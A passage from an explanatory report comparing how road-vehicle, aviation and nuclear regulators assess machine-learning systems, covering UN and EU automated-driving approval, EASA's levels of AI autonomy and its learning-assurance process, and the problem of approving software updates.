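| After sale | Monitoring and reports to the authority | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | Safety processes for the whole life of the product |

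*Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes how regulators usually rely mainly on evidence submitted before sale where an authority approves vehicles, and on reports received after sale where manufacturers certify themselves. The UN rules rely on both, because they require a large file before sale as well as reports on vehicles in use.

### Has approval moved the experiment onto public roads?

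The EU has approved automated driving systems on similar principles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University considers the result an experiment on the public. Eriksson starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave for why outsiders cannot see into an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the training to understand it, and learned models are too complex for anyone to follow. Eriksson adds the behaviour that emerges only when a machine operates in an open physical environment. No laboratory can fully inspect this behaviour, even with complete access to the software.

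On this account, the EU regulation deals with the problem in three ways. It confines each system to an operational design domain, tests the whole vehicle's behaviour in scenarios rather than examining how each component works, and shifts part of the checking to road tests and surveillance after sale, so that testing and selling a product are no longer separate stages. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty. Regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after the cars are on the market, and other people on the road become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

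The Commission argues in the regulation's recitals that automated driving is too complex for tests alone to be enough, so manufacturers must also supply documentation, a safety management system and data from cars in use. The zero-failure rule supports this argument. The regulation, as adopted in 2022, gave an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 test vehicles running day and night, so no authority could establish this before approval.

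Eriksson's description is right, but stricter type approval would not solve the problem. The alternatives are to keep the cars off the road or to limit the experiment. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomes the UN rules but comes close to accepting Eriksson's description. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not the definitive validation of the technology.

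The remaining criticism concerns consent and control. People in a drug trial agree to take part, and someone has the duty to stop the trial if it goes badly. Pedestrians have not agreed to anything, so it matters a great deal whether bad results lead to action. The UN rules still look unfinished on this point. In October the Commission proposed amendments that include an emergency plan for failures affecting a whole fleet, and an explicit link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. The Commission would hardly need to propose these if the adopted text already dealt with them properly. When GRVA's chairman, Richard Damm, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety", he was addressing the separate question of whether negotiations between countries had weakened it.

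### Aviation: four levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the relationship between the AI and its users. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorting engine data for later study |
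| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Warning the crew of a no-entry sign |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it | Taxiing the aircraft while a pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Flying a cargo drone |

EASA bases its levels on what the person still contributes, unlike the levels for cars, which depend on how much of the driving the system does. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, suitable alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover.

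EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It is a consultation document and is not binding. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which cover data and model quality, the explanations people need, human oversight, and ethics. The amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how much people rely on the system.

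### Learning assurance, from data to aircraft

The part that replaces conventional software assurance is called learning assurance. It answers the objection that engineers cannot trace a trained network's weights to a requirement, which the aviation industry's own standards committee had raised. EASA developed the idea in a series of concept papers, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Take Pai's system for detecting no-entry signs during taxiing. In simplified form, the steps are:

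| Step | What the developer does | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | States which signs the network must detect, from what distance and in what conditions | Nobody has set a limit on missed signs |
| Data management | Collects and labels images, checks that they cover those conditions, and separates training images from test images | There are no pictures of wet taxiways at night |
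| Training | Chooses the network and its settings, and records them so that others can repeat the work | A small change in the settings gives a very different network |
| Checking the trained model | Tests it on images it has not trained on | It works well only at the airports in the training data |
| Implementation | Converts the model for the aircraft's computer, often by rounding its weights | The computer does not support part of the model |
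| Checking the installed model | Repeats the tests on that computer | It misses signs that the original model detected |
| Independent review | Has other people examine the data and the training | Test images have slipped into the training set |

Developers can easily overlook the separate check after installation. Pai calculated that the network could be allowed to miss a sign in at most 12.4% of images if the misses were independent. If the original model missed 10% and rounding in the installed version raised this to 13%, the system would exceed the limit even though the data and training had not changed.

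Learning assurance restores a kind of traceability. An assessor who finds that the network misses worn signs can check whether the data contained any, and then whether the requirement called for them. The assessor still cannot explain a single weight. The method also depends on someone having thought of worn signs, so it makes omissions easier to find but does not guarantee that anyone will find them.

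### Where the aviation rules stand

NPA 2025-07 sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. EASA's paper for the September 2026 conference lists NPA 2025-07 and a third issue of the concept paper, proposed on 3 June 2026, but no second proposal.

The matching industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, is late as well. It is meant to do for machine learning roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft. The publication target has slipped to 31 December 2026, which leaves little time after the group's meeting on 7 December. Documents with supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system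 learns by trial and error.

For now, a company that wants to fly with a learned component has to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project. According to EASA's 2024 paper, its objectives can serve as preparation for approval until formal rules exist, but they are not definitive guidance.

### Cars and aircraft compared

| | Road vehicles under UN Regulation 185 | Aircraft in Europe |
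|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | The authority that grants approval, on behalf of all the countries that accept it | The aviation authority, often in contact with the developer from early in the project |
| What it examines most closely | The company's processes and its argument about the whole vehicle | The data, training and testing of each learned component, linked to the aircraft's safety assessment |
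| What may change after approval | Software, through an audited update process | The approved design, once the developer has shown that the change is safe |
| What the rules leave out | Driver assistance | In the draft standard, models that keep learning in service; in the 2024 guidance, Level 3 and anything but machine learning |

The sectors differ most in how they treat updates. Robotaxi software changes too often for an authority to repeat the whole assessment each time. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further, with an audited AI management system that would remove the need to reapprove model updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). That would suit developers and let them repair a dangerous fault quickly. But an audit of the company's processes will not show whether a particular update has made the network worse at something it used to do well. A reasonable compromise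 would let small updates through on the manufacturer's own tests and require an outside check whenever the network that detects people or closed lanes changes.

Aviation avoids this problem but moves more slowly. Its developers can freeze a model for years because runway signs change little from year to year and a pilot is usually there to notice a mistake. A driverless car's surroundings change more, and it has no driver to notice mistakes. Carmakers could still adopt aviation's approach to data. The UN rules require a convincing argument about the whole vehicle, and an authority could judge that argument more easily if it could also see which conditions the training images covered.

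Nuclear regulators separate safety from other functions more strictly than regulators in either of the other sectors. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects evidence that the developers of a computer-based safety system worked to a high standard at every stage, and that independent reviewers examined the finished product. Both kinds of evidence would be hard to produce for a neural network, so designers have good reason to keep it out of the safety system. An inspection robot like the one described earlier might use a network to navigate and a separate, simple circuit for emergency stops, so that the regulator can concentrate on the circuit. But if the robot stops permanently in a radioactive area, people may have to go in to retrieve it.
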